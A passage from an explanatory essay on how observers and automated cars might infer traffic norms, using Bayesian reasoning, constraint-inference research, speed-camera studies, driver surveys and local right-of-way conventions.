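Probability of the norm: 0.4615 / (0.4615 + 0.1772) = 0.72

The four extra passes have moved the probability from 0.71 to 0.72. If five different drivers had passed slowly, each would have brought their own taste, and the observer could simply multiply the single-pass chances:

With the norm: 0.845⁵ = 0.4308

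Without the norm: 0.34⁵ = 0.0045

Probability of the norm: 0.4308 / (0.4308 + 0.0045) = 0.99

If there is no norm, one car repeatedly passing slowly can be explained by a driver who likes going slowly, and such drivers are common. Five different drivers would each need their own reason to pass slowly, which happens less than once in 200 times.

Even after twenty slow passes by the same driver, the probability of the norm would be only 0.76. The observer learns mainly about the driver. After five passes, the probability that this person likes going slowly has risen from 0.30 to 0.64. For each of the five different drivers, it is only 0.34, because the norm largely explains their speed. If four of the five drivers go slowly and one speeds past, the probability of the norm is still 0.90.

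The calculation treats the five drivers as independent, but in traffic they often aren't. When five cars pass in a queue, the last four may be slow because the first one is, so the observer learns little more than it would from one car. A camera that can't tell cars apart will also count one neighbor who drives by five times as five drivers, which raises the probability to 0.99 when it should be 0.72.

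### Whether people reason this way

In the example, liking to go slowly is unrelated to the norm. People may not think of norms that way, and Tan and Ong tested this by giving 200 people in the United States two short illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who has been watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops a crumpled piece of paper on a city street while Darcy watches.

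For each story, about three quarters of the participants estimated the probabilities needed for the calculation, such as how likely someone is to return a tray if they don't want to but the norm exists. The rest saw what the characters did and directly judged how likely the norm and the desires were. Tan and Ong used the estimated probabilities in three causal models and two stripped-down ones, then measured how closely each model's results correlated with the direct judgments, with 1 being a perfect match.

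| Model | Tray story | Litter story |
|---|---|---|
| Norm affects both what people want and what they do | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norm affects what people do, not what they want | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norm affects what people do only by changing what they want | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only, no norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only, no desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

For littering, leaving out either the norm or the desires made the predictions clearly worse, so people seem to use both. For tray returns, the best predictions came from the model in which a norm works only by changing desires. But the participants' ratings contradicted that model, because they thought a norm makes people return trays even when their desires stay the same. A model with no norm predicted as well as the one with both links. Tan and Ong concede that the tray story is inconclusive and suspect that participants differed too much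 in their assumptions.

They still favor the model in which a norm affects both desires and actions. Its average correlation of 0.939 is only slightly higher than the 0.931 of the model in which a norm does not affect desires. The better evidence is that, when asked, participants said for both stories that a norm changes what people want as well as what they do.

In both stories, participants thought the norm less likely after Bailey broke it by leaving the tray, and more likely again after Casey objected. Many were almost sure of the norm from the start, so good behavior could raise their estimates only slightly. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in a setting so unfamiliar that people have no idea what the norms are.

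If norms do shape desires, the 30% in the street example becomes hard to estimate. Residents who have obeyed a slow-down norm for years may come to like driving slowly. An observer who surveys them might find that 60% like it and wrongly assume that just as many would like it without the norm. Seeing five different slow drivers would then raise the probability of the norm to only 0.89. Measuring tastes on streets without the norm would be safer, if the observer knew which streets those were.

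### Learning a whole set of rules

The observer on the residential street already had the right rule in mind and only had to decide whether it was in force. A newcomer also has to work out what the rules are. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that do this. They added norms to a Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act step by step in a shared world and each collects its own reward. They call the result a norm-augmented Markov game. They tested the agents in a grid world with apples and a river, not on roads.

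The agents earn reward by eating apples. Apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so someone has to clean it. Parts of the grid belong to particular agents, and some agents have the role of cleaner or farmer.

Oldenburg and Tan first define which rules are possible. A prohibition consists of an action and a result that must not follow from it, such as moving onto a square that holds apples and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty must clean it within 20 steps. Varying the conditions and thresholds gives 68 candidate rules. Each rule is a test that returns 0 if an agent's history so far complies with it and 1 if it doesn't.

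Next, they make a breach costly to an agent that believes in the rule:

adjusted reward = own reward − Σ (probability of the rule × cost of breaking it × result of the test)

The sum runs over all candidate rules. Suppose an agent gains 1 from eating an apple and loses 5 by breaking the territory rule. An agent that gives the rule a probability of 0.1 expects to lose 0.5 and takes the apple, but at a probability of 0.4 it expects to lose 2 and leaves it. In practice, the agents used shortcuts, such as obeying any rule whose probability had passed a threshold.

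The newcomer learns the rules by Bayesian inference. For each candidate rule, it calculates how an agent would act if it knew the rule and otherwise pursued its own reward, and compares this with what the others do. An agent that walks around a neighbor's apples has passed up a reward, so the territory rule becomes more probable. The newcomer assumes that all the others follow the same rules and know them for certain. This assumption is often false, but it means the newcomer doesn't have to work out what each agent thinks the rules are.

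In the main test, three experienced agents followed five rules, and a newcomer observed them for 300 steps. Earlier methods that learn norms by trial and error needed millions of steps. If a rule counts as learned at a probability of 0.95, the newcomer had learned 83% of the true rules by the end, on average over 13 runs, but only 32% of the rules it had learned were true. That is about four true rules and nine false ones.

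Some of the false rules overlapped with true ones. An agent that cleans the river whenever it is more than 30% dirty also cleans it whenever it is more than 40% dirty. Because the software updated each rule separately, it counted the same behavior as evidence for both the true rule and the false one, even though the true rule was enough to explain it. Other false rules came from situations that never arose. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody moved while it was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer inferred a rule against moving at such times. Oldenburg and Tan call these "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Similarly, a system that learned from recordings of a dry summer could infer that people must not drive in the rain.

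The newcomer also largely missed a real rule, giving it an average probability of only 0.4 after 300 steps. The rule required farmers to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to run after the cleaner to do it and often failed. A driver who means to let a bus pull out but can't brake in time leaves the same kind of misleading evidence.

In another experiment, three agents started without any rules and learned from each other by trying rules out. They converged on the same rules, many of which served no purpose. Automated cars that learn from recordings of other automated cars might settle on a pointless custom in the same way, and their agreement would look like evidence for the custom.

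These results come from favorable conditions. The agents could see everything the others did, and the list of 68 candidate rules included every true rule, but nobody has such a list for traffic.

### Learning limits from what drivers leave undone

A related approach in robotics, constraint inference, also relies on the rewards that people pass up. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) reason that if a competent demonstrator could have reached the goal by a path with a higher reward but didn't, that path must break some constraint. The researcher therefore has to know what the demonstrator finds rewarding. Chou and colleagues assume this deliberately, because if the constraint is treated as another penalty in the reward, it becomes unclear whether a person moved to avoid the penalty or because they liked the path. The three drivers doing 60 in a 50 zone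 presented the same ambiguity. If a researcher knew that one of them would like to do 80, the choice to do 60 would show how much that driver minds the limit.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this reasoning to rank possible constraints. They change the maximum-entropy formula so that a trajectory that breaks a constraint has probability zero, and its probability is redistributed among the remaining trajectories. Adding a constraint therefore makes the recorded trajectories more probable, as long as it doesn't rule any of them out. The best constraint is the one that removes the most probability from trajectories that nobody took.

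Suppose a model based only on travel time predicts that 60% of drivers at a junction will use the bus lane and 1% the shoulder, but none of 20 recorded drivers uses either. Forbidding the bus lane raises the combined probability of all other choices from 40% to 100%, so each recorded drive becomes 2.5 times as likely, and all 20 together become about 90 million times as likely. Forbidding only the shoulder makes the 20 drives together about 1.2 times as likely. The algorithm would forbid the bus lane first, then add constraints one at a time until the next one hardly improved the fit. It might never forbid the shoulder, because so few drivers would use it even if it were allowed.

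This resembles the reasoning about the five slow drivers, but it allows no exceptions. If even one of the 20 drivers uses the bus lane, the algorithm cannot learn a rule against it, whereas one fast driver still left the slow-down norm at 0.90. Requiring every driver to comply is a serious limitation on real roads, where somebody breaks almost every rule. Scobee and Sastry hope to relax this requirement.

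They tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a space with an obstacle on the floor. They had already used walks through the same space without the obstacle to learn a reward that favored short paths. Comparing the two sets of walks, the algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three empty squares of floor as forbidden.

Such errors can get much worse, because a constraint that forbids everything nobody did fits the data best. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, explain how varied tasks can prevent this. If every recorded driver goes straight through a junction, a ban on turning left fits perfectly, but a recording of one driver turning left to get home rules it out. Kim and colleagues therefore learn one constraint from many tasks with different goals, assuming that the same limits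 apply to all of them. The software first finds the best way to do each task under its current constraint. It then changes the constraint to penalize what its solutions do and the demonstrators don't, and repeats both steps.

In the paper's hardest test, a simulated robot could not see the walls of a maze and had to infer them from experts' routes. When the software learned from a single task, it inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and combining the ten didn't work either. The software approximately recovered the maze when it learned one constraint from all ten tasks together.

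Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more data. Kim and colleagues' proof requires the experts to show as many distinct behaviors as there are combinations of situation and action, and each behavior must reach the constraint's limit. They think this is too much to expect, so they aim for constraints that keep a system safe on the kinds of task it is likely to meet. For road data, the proof suggests that variety among drivers matters more than their number. A thousand commuters who all go straight on provide no evidence about left turns, and drivers in no hurry provide little about a speed limit because they would drive below it anyway.

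In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) applied constraint inference to real traffic. They trained a model on drone recordings of urban intersections from the inD dataset. The model scores each small step of a car's motion by how much it departs from what the recorded drivers did, and a planner then looks for a fast route on which every step stays within a threshold. They report that the planner broke this learned constraint 0.00% of the time, including on roundabouts and highways, without further training.

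That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the planner had to satisfy the learned constraint and Geng and colleagues then used the same constraint to count violations. Rival planners did about as well, with violation rates of 0.00% to 0.08% on a second inD recording, compared with 0.08% for the researchers' planner. The rival with the 0.00% rate, a simple search method, broke the limits on speed and motion 32% of the time on that recording. If such driving satisfies the learned constraint, the constraint is probably too loose to capture how people drive. The researchers' planner also came closer to the car ahead than the minimum distance 3.3% of the time on that recording, and more than 4.5% of the time on the roundabouts and highways.

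Even a tighter constraint would not isolate the norms. Geng and colleagues use one learned constraint for both road obstacles and human driving behavior, and they intend it to capture comfort preferences as well as social norms. For example, a traffic island and a custom of leaving room for cyclists would both show up as places where cars don't go.

### When drivers agree without a norm

Suppose the five slow drivers on the residential street were avoiding a pothole. The observer splits the starting probability of 0.5 equally between a norm and a pothole, and assumes that the pothole would slow each kind of driver exactly as often as the norm would. After five different slow drivers, the norm and the pothole each have a probability of 0.49. After five hundred, each has 0.50. The observer becomes nearly certain that something shared is slowing people down, but the odds between the norm and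 the pothole stay even. An observer who hasn't thought of potholes would give the norm the whole 0.99 after five drivers.

Sixteen people avoided the obstacle that Scobee and Sastry put on the floor, but they were avoiding something like a pothole, not following a norm. Their paper also gives the example of a car that stays below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and below a certain acceleration because of its engine, and it counts both as constraints. Chou and colleagues mention the scene of an accident, which every driver must avoid wherever they are going. A robot that only has to cross the room can ignore these distinctions, but a car needs them if it is going to apply what it learned to the next street, where there is no pothole.

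Incentives can produce the same agreement. A speed camera gives everyone a reason to slow down, including people who think the limit is absurd and would not mind if others broke it.

Differences between drivers can still help when the possible causes affect them differently. A pothole is a bigger hazard for a low sports car than for a truck with large tires, so if trucks slow down just as much, the pothole is a less likely explanation. A camera should matter less to a driver whose foreign plates prevent them from being fined.

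A shared bad habit is harder to detect this way. If nearly everyone rolls through a stop sign, whether or not they are late and whatever they drive, the recordings look the same as they would if a norm permitted it, even if each driver thinks it is wrong and is annoyed when others do it.

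## Checking the explanation against places, sanctions and what drivers say

An investigator needs evidence from outside the recordings to find out whether drivers who roll through a stop sign approve of doing so. The investigator can gather this evidence in five steps, starting with what drivers do when something around them changes and ending with what they say they want.

### Step 1: Change the surroundings

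A speed camera changes the risk of a fine but not the road, the limit or the driver's tastes. A change in cameras can therefore help distinguish the three drivers who all did 60 in a 50 zone, although their preferred speeds were 60, 65 and 80. Suppose the city removes a camera from their street, and each driver then gives the limit half as much weight. By the same formula as before, they would choose 60, 62.5 and 70.

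Ontario came close to running this experiment when it ended municipal speed cameras on November 14, 2025. The City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026) compares speeds at 104 sites before and after the shutdown. The speed that 85% of cars stay below rose by an average of 4.8 km/h, and the share of cars at least 11 km/h over the limit rose from 2.0% to 8.1%. CP24 (2026) reports that speeds increased at 101 of the 104 sites. On the 13 streets with a 30 km/h limit, 37.5% of cars exceeded it with the cameras running and 71.1% afterward, so about a third of cars there had apparently been keeping to the limit because of the cameras.

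Removing the cameras may have led some drivers to speed up for reasons other than no longer fearing a fine, though. The city counted cars and did not track individual drivers, so some of those who sped up may only have been keeping pace with others who no longer feared a ticket. The province's very public decision may also have made speeding seem more acceptable. Across all 104 sites, 56% of cars still kept to the limit without a camera. Their drivers may respect the law, like going slowly, or have been stuck behind another driver who kept to the limit.

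If cameras had taught drivers a new habit or norm, some of the improvement should remain after the cameras are gone. An earlier Toronto study suggests it doesn't. Cameras reduced speeding in school zones by 45%, but speeding returned to its previous level once the city removed them, according to Toronto Metropolitan University (2025). Ottawa may be a better test because its drivers had longer to adapt. Global News reports that compliance at the city's original camera sites rose from 16% to 87% over four years. Slow driving may have been becoming normal there, or more drivers may have learned where the cameras were. Five months after the camera shutdown, speeding at Ottawa's camera sites had risen too.

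Drivers also speed up again soon after they pass a working camera. Champness, Sheehan and Folkman (2005), in *Time and distance halo effects of an overtly deployed mobile speed camera*, logged speeds at several points along a road. Beside the camera, the share of vehicles over the limit fell from 53% to 16%, and the average speed fell by 6 km/h. The effect had disappeared by 1,500 meters past the camera, and ended as soon as the camera left. *Mobile marked and unmarked speed cameras* reports shorter distances, about 500 meters at urban sites and 1 kilometer at a rural one. At the urban sites, however, the effect lasted around an hour after the camera van had gone.

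These studies measured traffic, so they can't show what any one person did. In *Impact of Speed Limit Enforcement Cameras on Speed Behavior*, Amancio, Gadda and colleagues (2024) followed 13 drivers in their own cars past 16 fixed cameras in Curitiba, Brazil. They discarded trips on which a red light, a queue or a car ahead left the driver no chance to speed, which removes several rival explanations. In the remaining 116 trips, drivers slowed by an average of only 0.69 km/h at the camera. That is about 1.3% of their speed, which implies that the average driver was doing roughly 52 km/h in a 60 km/h zone and had little reason to brake. They also saw what they call a "kangaroo jump", in which drivers slow for the camera and speed up after it. In some conditions, drivers hardly slowed but still sped up afterward.

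Amancio and colleagues also cite a study by Oliveira and colleagues in which 40% of drivers were speeding 200 meters after a camera, compared with 33.6% on similar roads without one. Drivers may be making up for lost time. An engineer who collected demonstrations only on that stretch would overestimate how fast people like to drive, and one who collected them next to the camera would underestimate it.

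A speed camera would rule out some explanations for why the driver does 44 on the 30 km/h street. If the driver slows to 30 beside the camera and is back at 44 half a kilometer later, they evidently know the limit and are not speeding out of unthinking habit. But liking speed and feeling pressure from other drivers would both produce that pattern, since both would still be present after the driver passes the camera.

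Moving to another country changes the law, the police and the other drivers all at once, so it is a messier experiment, but it can show what people bring with them. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), the economists Fisman and Miguel studied parking violations by United Nations officials in Manhattan, where diplomatic immunity protected them from parking enforcement until 2002. Diplomats from countries that rank high on corruption indices ran up significantly more unpaid tickets than others in the same city with the same immunity. After the authorities gained the right to confiscate offenders' diplomatic plates, unpaid violations fell by almost 98%.

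Fisman and Miguel attribute the difference between countries to norms that the diplomats brought from home. That seems more likely than personal taste, because the pattern held across many people from each country, although diplomats from different countries may differ in other ways. Someone who learned only from recordings made after 2002, when violations dropped sharply, would have seen most diplomats parking much as the law requires, and might have wrongly concluded that they all respected parking rules equally.

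### Step 2: Look for sanctions

If drivers regularly get honked at for doing something, other people probably object to it. Tan and Ong's participants recognized that a rebuke can restore belief in a norm that someone has just broken. Horns, gestures, tailgating and fines are therefore worth recording along with the cars' positions, but most trajectory data leave them out.

Police and other drivers can enforce opposite rules, with fines for exceeding the speed limit and honking for keeping to it. Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, held eight group discussions with 58 American drivers and then surveyed more than 16,000. One 26-year-old in the discussions felt obliged both to obey the limit and to keep up with everyone else on the highway, and described getting beeped at. Another driver complained about people who drive near the limit, and spoke of "treating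 the speed limit like a minimum". A third asked whether going with the flow would work as an excuse when the police pull you over, and two others said no. In the survey, 59% agreed that people who want to drive at the limit should stay out of the left lane.

So a driver can be punished for obeying the law as well as for breaking it. A system that treats every honk as a sign of bad driving would learn to speed on such a highway. One that learned only from fines would do better but still wouldn't find the posted limit. On average, Steinbach and colleagues' respondents thought police wouldn't act on a 25 mph residential street until a driver reached 35 mph. If they are right, the system would infer a limit of 35 from the fines on that street.

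Sanctions are also ambiguous, since a driver who honks may be defending a shared rule or may just be late. Tan and Ong allow for this by giving the person who objects a personal desire, which can explain the rebuke without a norm. The best evidence for a norm is a rebuke from someone who has nothing to gain. For example, a driver in the through lane might honk at a car that cuts into the exit line, even though the cut doesn't delay that driver. As with slow passes, the evidence is stronger if the rebukes come from different people.

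Some signals are easy to misread. In the survey, 28% of drivers said they flash their headlights to warn others of speed enforcement. A person labeling video might mistake such a flash for a rebuke. A lack of honking at a junction also doesn't show that people approve of what drivers do there. It may be that nobody minds, that everyone complies, or that the people who mind are on foot and can't honk.

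### Step 3: Ask what people approve of

Surveys can measure drivers' beliefs, which cameras can't record. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports the latest round of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's yearly American survey, which 2,699 licensed drivers answered in the summer of 2025. The survey asks drivers whether people important to them would approve of various behaviors, and whether they have done those things themselves in the past 30 days.

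| Behavior | Expect disapproval | Did it in past 30 days | Think police likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 83% | 48% | 62% |
| 10 mph over on a residential street | 90% | 37% | 44% |
| Running a light that had just turned red | 95% | 28% | 49% |
| Holding and talking on a phone | 85% | 32% | 41% |
| Driving when possibly over the alcohol limit | 97% | 7% | 63% |

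Many drivers speed even though they expect disapproval. Only about 17% thought the people close to them would approve of driving 15 over the speed limit on a freeway. Even if all of them had done it, at least 31% of all drivers would have done it while expecting disapproval. Someone who inferred from the traffic that these drivers expected approval would be wrong.

Drivers consider speeding and drunk driving about equally likely to get someone caught, yet far fewer admit to driving drunk. Heavier penalties and fewer occasions to drive drunk must explain part of the difference. But disapproval of drunk driving is also much stronger, since 86% expect complete disapproval of driving over the alcohol limit, compared with 41% for speeding on a freeway.

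Bicchieri's account of social norms may explain why so many people speed even though they expect disapproval. In that account, whether people follow a norm depends partly on whether they expect enough others to follow it. Most people probably lack that expectation, since 91% in the same survey said that drivers in their area go too fast on freeways. Respondents who thought risky driving was more common in their neighborhood were also more likely to report driving that way themselves.

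These figures are limited because the survey has no question about whether respondents themselves condemn speeding, and because the people important to a driver may be a spouse and parents, whose views needn't match those of the driver behind. Drivers' judgments of speeding also depend on the margin over the limit. Steinbach and colleagues found that on a 25 mph street, 40% of drivers would call 30 mph speeding and 85% would say the same of 35 mph. There may well be a norm against going 10 mph over the limit, and a researcher who tested only whether people obey the posted limit would miss it.

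Steinbach and colleagues also asked drivers why they speed. The most common reasons that drivers said often or always applied to them were getting around slow drivers (31%), arriving sooner (25%), not holding up traffic (21%) and "that's just how I normally drive" (19%). Fewer wanted to avoid annoying other drivers (15%), and only 9% cited the pleasure of driving fast. These answers suggest that habit and other people are more common causes of speeding than a love of speed, though consideration for others is also a more flattering reason to give in a survey.

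When the survey asked drivers what stops them from speeding, 79% named tickets and 72% accidents, while 44% mentioned the law and 35% said speeding isn't right. This fits how quickly drivers speed up again after passing a camera.

Krupka and Weber designed a method that rewards people for reporting the shared view instead of their own. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), participants read about someone dividing money with a stranger and rated how socially appropriate each possible division was. They earned a bonus if their rating matched the one most others gave. The ratings helped predict how other people divided real money when the rules of the game changed.

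The same method could work for driving. A resident of the 30 km/h street who sees nothing wrong with driving at 44, but thinks most neighbors do, would earn more by rating it inappropriate. The investigator has to decide whose views count, because a panel of parents and a panel of commuters could agree on different answers. Traffic adds its own problem because the posted limit is an obvious answer for strangers to agree on. Participants may match each other by reciting the law even where nobody enforces or respects it.

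In *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016), Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured how much people care about following rules. Participants moved a figure across a screen past a row of traffic lights. The rule was to wait at each red light until it turned green, but waiting cost money and nobody penalized those who walked on. Participants who waited longer also behaved more generously and cooperatively in games with money.

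A test like this could supply the missing weight that each of the three drivers in the 50 zone gives to the limit. If the driver doing 60 turns out to be a strict rule follower, they would probably prefer to drive faster than 60. But the test uses small payments and a cartoon traffic light, so its results may not carry over to a morning commute. It also doesn't show which rule a person would follow when the limit is 50 and the drivers behind are pressing them to go 65.

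### Step 4: Have people judge driving

People who watch a drive have no reason to hurry, and they can judge maneuvers that no recorded driver tried. Helou and colleagues used such judgments in *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021). They prepared 92 traffic scenarios with several ways of driving through each, and asked people to choose the better of two. Experts had written 14 driving rules, and the researchers scored how badly each drive broke each rule. Models using only these scores predicted most of the choices.

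This partly explains the judgments as well as predicting them. If people accept a drive that crosses a lane line to leave a cyclist more room, they apparently rank the cyclist's space above the line. With enough comparisons between drives, an investigator can work out an order of priority, including exceptions that drivers rarely get to demonstrate. But the results depend on which drives the researchers showed and which rules they scored. A judge may also choose a drive because they personally like a smooth ride, so the investigator still has to look for what many judges share.

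Surrounding traffic strongly affected such judgments in Steinbach and colleagues' discussion groups, where participants watched videos of cars and said whether the driver was speeding. They mostly considered whether the car kept pace with the others and seemed under control. If it did both, they rarely called it speeding, even when they suspected it was over the limit. Their sense of what is acceptable had come to include what is common. An investigator could separate the two by showing the same car at the same speed on an empty road and in fast traffic. If people object only on the empty road, they are judging the car against the cars around it.

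### Step 5: Ask drivers what they want from a car

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues tested whether people want a car to copy their own driving style. Fifteen people drove in a simulator. Later they rode in simulated automated cars that drove in different styles, including the participant's own, and said which they preferred. Participants tended to prefer a style more defensive than their own, and they tended to think that the style they preferred was their own.

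If people generally want a car to drive more cautiously than they do, a reward fitted perfectly to someone's driving would still produce a car that annoys or frightens them. They may drive faster than they want to be driven because they feel safer in control, traffic pushes them to, or they don't realize how they drive. A simulator study of fifteen people can't establish which. A simulator also lacks the jolts that make hard braking unpleasant, and the preferences varied with the driving situation. The finding is a good reason to ask owners how they want to be driven, but not to make every car drive cautiously.

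What people want from a car also depends on whose car it is. Steinbach and colleagues asked about a device that slows the car to the speed limit unless the driver taps a pedal to override it. Of those surveyed, 35% wanted one in their next car. Another 40% did not, but wanted it in the cars of at least half the driver groups listed, which included people with a record of risky driving. The share who wanted the device for themselves fell to 23% if drivers could not override it. A company that asks only its own customers will therefore find more support for letting drivers choose their speed than one that asks the people who share the road with them.

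### What a takeover shows

People supervising self-driving cars provide another kind of evidence when they take the wheel. Unlike an ordinary demonstration, a takeover shows what the person rejected as well as what they did instead.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, built a training method on this, which they tested in a driving simulator and on robot tasks. The software forecasts the car's path over the next few moments and displays it. If the supervisor expects trouble, they take over. The software records that the human's action was better than the car's, both at that moment and at a number of positions along the forecast path. For each such pair, training tries to reduce

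penalty = −log σ(β × [log p(human's action) − log p(car's action)])

Here p is the probability that the car's software chooses an action, β sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.69 if the two actions are equally likely and 0.11 if the human's action is nine times as likely as the other.

Applying one correction to many positions saves the supervisor from repeating it, but some of those positions may not need it. If someone brakes for a pedestrian, the software may also learn to brake at forecast positions beyond the crossing, where there is nothing to brake for. Cai and colleagues prove that a good setting must balance this error against the risk of covering too few dangerous positions.

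The formula does not include the supervisor's reason for intervening. Cai and colleagues take an intervention to mean that the car's plan would have been "unsafe or undesirable", which is enough for teaching a car to stay on the road but not for explaining why someone speeds on the 30 km/h street. If a car is doing 30 there and its owner presses the pedal until it does 44, the owner could, for example, enjoy speed or be reacting to a horn behind. The same uncertainty applies to a human driver on film.

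Drivers also take over to change the route, to show a friend how the car handles, or because they are nervous about something the car has already detected. When they do nothing, they may be content or looking at a phone. Developers could learn more by asking drivers for the reason right away, or by comparing takeovers on the same street with and without a car close behind. If a driver speeds up only when another car is close behind, pressure from that car is a more likely cause than personal preference.

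### When the steps disagree

Some findings seem to conflict only because the steps answer different questions. In the same town, drivers can slow for cameras, honk at people who obey the limit, and say in a survey that speeding is wrong. The slowing shows what changes their behavior, the honking shows what some of them demand of each other, and the survey answers show what they expect their families to think. The investigator doesn't need to combine these into one verdict, because a town can have one norm among drivers in a hurry and another among residents. Whether a car should keep to the approved speed or the common one is a separate question.

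When two steps address the same question, the one with the better method should usually take priority. Measurement is the better method for finding out what people do. In a survey by the Canadian Automobile Association, 52% of Ontario drivers said they were unlikely to speed up after a camera zone, according to the City of Brampton. Champness and colleagues' loggers showed that drivers, as a group, had almost returned to their old speeds within 1,500 meters. The two groups of drivers lived in different places and decades, but anyone predicting speeds beyond a camera should still rely more on the loggers. Surveys are better for finding out what people approve of, because traffic counts can't distinguish a driver who approves of what they're doing from one who is ashamed of it.

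Evidence about a single driver can still conflict. Suppose an investigator can't decide whether someone does 44 because they like it or because others press them, and gives the two explanations even odds. The driver turns out to do 44 just as often with nobody behind, which the investigator judges four times as likely if the cause is taste. But the driver claims to speed only to avoid annoying people. That answer favors pressure, but perhaps only by two to one, because people who like speed often say it too. Together, the two findings make the odds two to one in favor of taste. If the driver repeats the claim in a second interview, the odds should hardly change, because any wish to look considerate would affect both answers.

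These ratios are guesses, but writing them down lets a colleague dispute them. If the ratio is two to one, it would be worth checking whether the same driver slows down on a street where the usual pace is 30.

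## Learning local conventions that the law does not settle

Speed limits are posted, but in many encounters on the road the law doesn't specify who goes first, or it does and local drivers follow a different order. A newcomer, whether a person or an automated car, then has to learn what local drivers expect.

### Two cars at a narrowing

Suppose parked vans leave room for only one car at a time on a sloping two-way street, and neither a sign nor the traffic code gives one direction priority. An uphill driver and a downhill driver reach the gap at the same time, and each can go or wait. The table shows how many seconds each driver loses, with the uphill driver's loss first.

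| | Downhill driver waits | Downhill driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Uphill driver waits | 10, 10 | 5, 0 |
| Uphill driver goes | 0, 5 | 30, 30 |

If both drivers go, they meet in the middle and one has to reverse. If both wait, neither moves until one gives up. If the uphill driver goes and the downhill driver waits, neither can do better by switching alone. The uphill driver would lose 10 seconds instead of 0 by waiting, and the downhill driver would lose 30 instead of 5 by going. The same holds when the downhill driver goes first. Both orders are equilibria, like keeping left and keeping right in Lewis's example, although here each driver would rather be the one who goes.

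Having no convention is worse than having either one. If the other driver goes with probability p, a driver who goes loses 30p seconds on average, and one who waits loses 5p + 10(1 − p). The two losses are equal when p is 2/7, so drivers with no shared expectation might each end up going about 29% of the time. Each would then lose an average of about 8.6 seconds per encounter, compared with 5 seconds for the driver who always waits under a convention.

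Knowing what the drivers want doesn't determine who goes first. Both want to lose less time, and their payoffs are symmetric. Suppose the uphill driver is late and minds each lost second ten times as much. That driver's payoffs are all multiplied by ten, but the best reply to each choice by the other driver stays the same, so both orders remain equilibria. Urgency would matter only if both drivers could see it and expected the hurried one to go first, and that shared expectation would itself be a convention.

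A safety rule doesn't settle which car goes first either. A ban on entering the gap while another car is in it prevents the 30-second outcome but allows either order. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out mathematical rules for who is to blame in a crash, assumes that the priority between routes is already known. A green light gives a route priority, for example, but a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the intersection, because right of way is "given, not taken". This covers what drivers should do when somebody violates the priority, but the narrowing has no priority until local drivers establish one.

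So the newcomer has to learn the custom by watching. Perhaps uphill cars go first on this street, or perhaps whoever arrives first does. Twenty encounters in which the uphill car also arrived first fit both customs, but a single encounter in which the downhill car arrived first and still waited favors the first.

### Where practice departs from the written rule

Local practice can even contradict the law on who goes first. Norwegian law lets cyclists ride across a zebra crossing but requires them to yield to cars when they do. In *The Zebra Crossing Game* (2017), the transport researcher Torkel Bjørnskau found that drivers often yield to them anyway, and used game theory to explain why. As at the narrowing, either side can go first if both expect it. An automated car that relied on the written rule would keep going toward a cyclist who expects it to stop.

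Pittsburgh has a similar custom at traffic lights. When the light turns green, the first driver waiting to turn left often goes ahead of the oncoming cars, whose drivers hold back for a moment. The law gives the oncoming cars priority, so an oncoming driver from out of town who sets off promptly on green is acting legally but may hit the turning car.

Merging late can be polite in one place and rude in another. German traffic law requires drivers to take turns where a lane ends, so a driver who stays in the closing lane until the end is doing what others expect. Where people line up early, the same driver looks like someone cutting into a line of cars waiting to exit.

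Drivers also negotiate who goes first, mostly by how they move. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen studied this in *The Halting Problem* (2023), using online videos of cars driven by Waymo's and Tesla's software. Some of the cars failed to yield, and some failed to go after another road user had yielded to them. An early, gentle slowdown usually means "after you", so when a car slows because its software is unsure, other drivers may think it is yielding. The videos show that a car can confuse other road users even when it avoids a crash. People tend to post awkward moments, so we can't tell from the videos how common these failures were, and both companies have changed their software a great deal since then.

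### Copying the locals

The most direct way to learn a convention is to imitate people who follow it. If drivers on the sloping street let uphill cars through, a network trained by behavior cloning on recordings of that street will tend to do so too, even if its developers don't know about the custom. However, the network will also learn to speed as the local drivers do.

Imitation also needs a lot of data, since the network has to learn how to steer and brake from the same recordings that contain the custom. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the amount of data in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They put a strong imitation model called SMART in control of one car in nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings, while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. After learning from 30 minutes of driving, the model caused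 a collision in 12.5% of scenes. The rate was 3.3% with 30 hours and 1.6% with 52 days.

### Letting cars work it out among themselves

Self-play doesn't use recordings. Copies of the same software drive together in a simulator, and each earns reward for reaching its destination and loses reward for crashing. As the software improves, the traffic around it also drives better.

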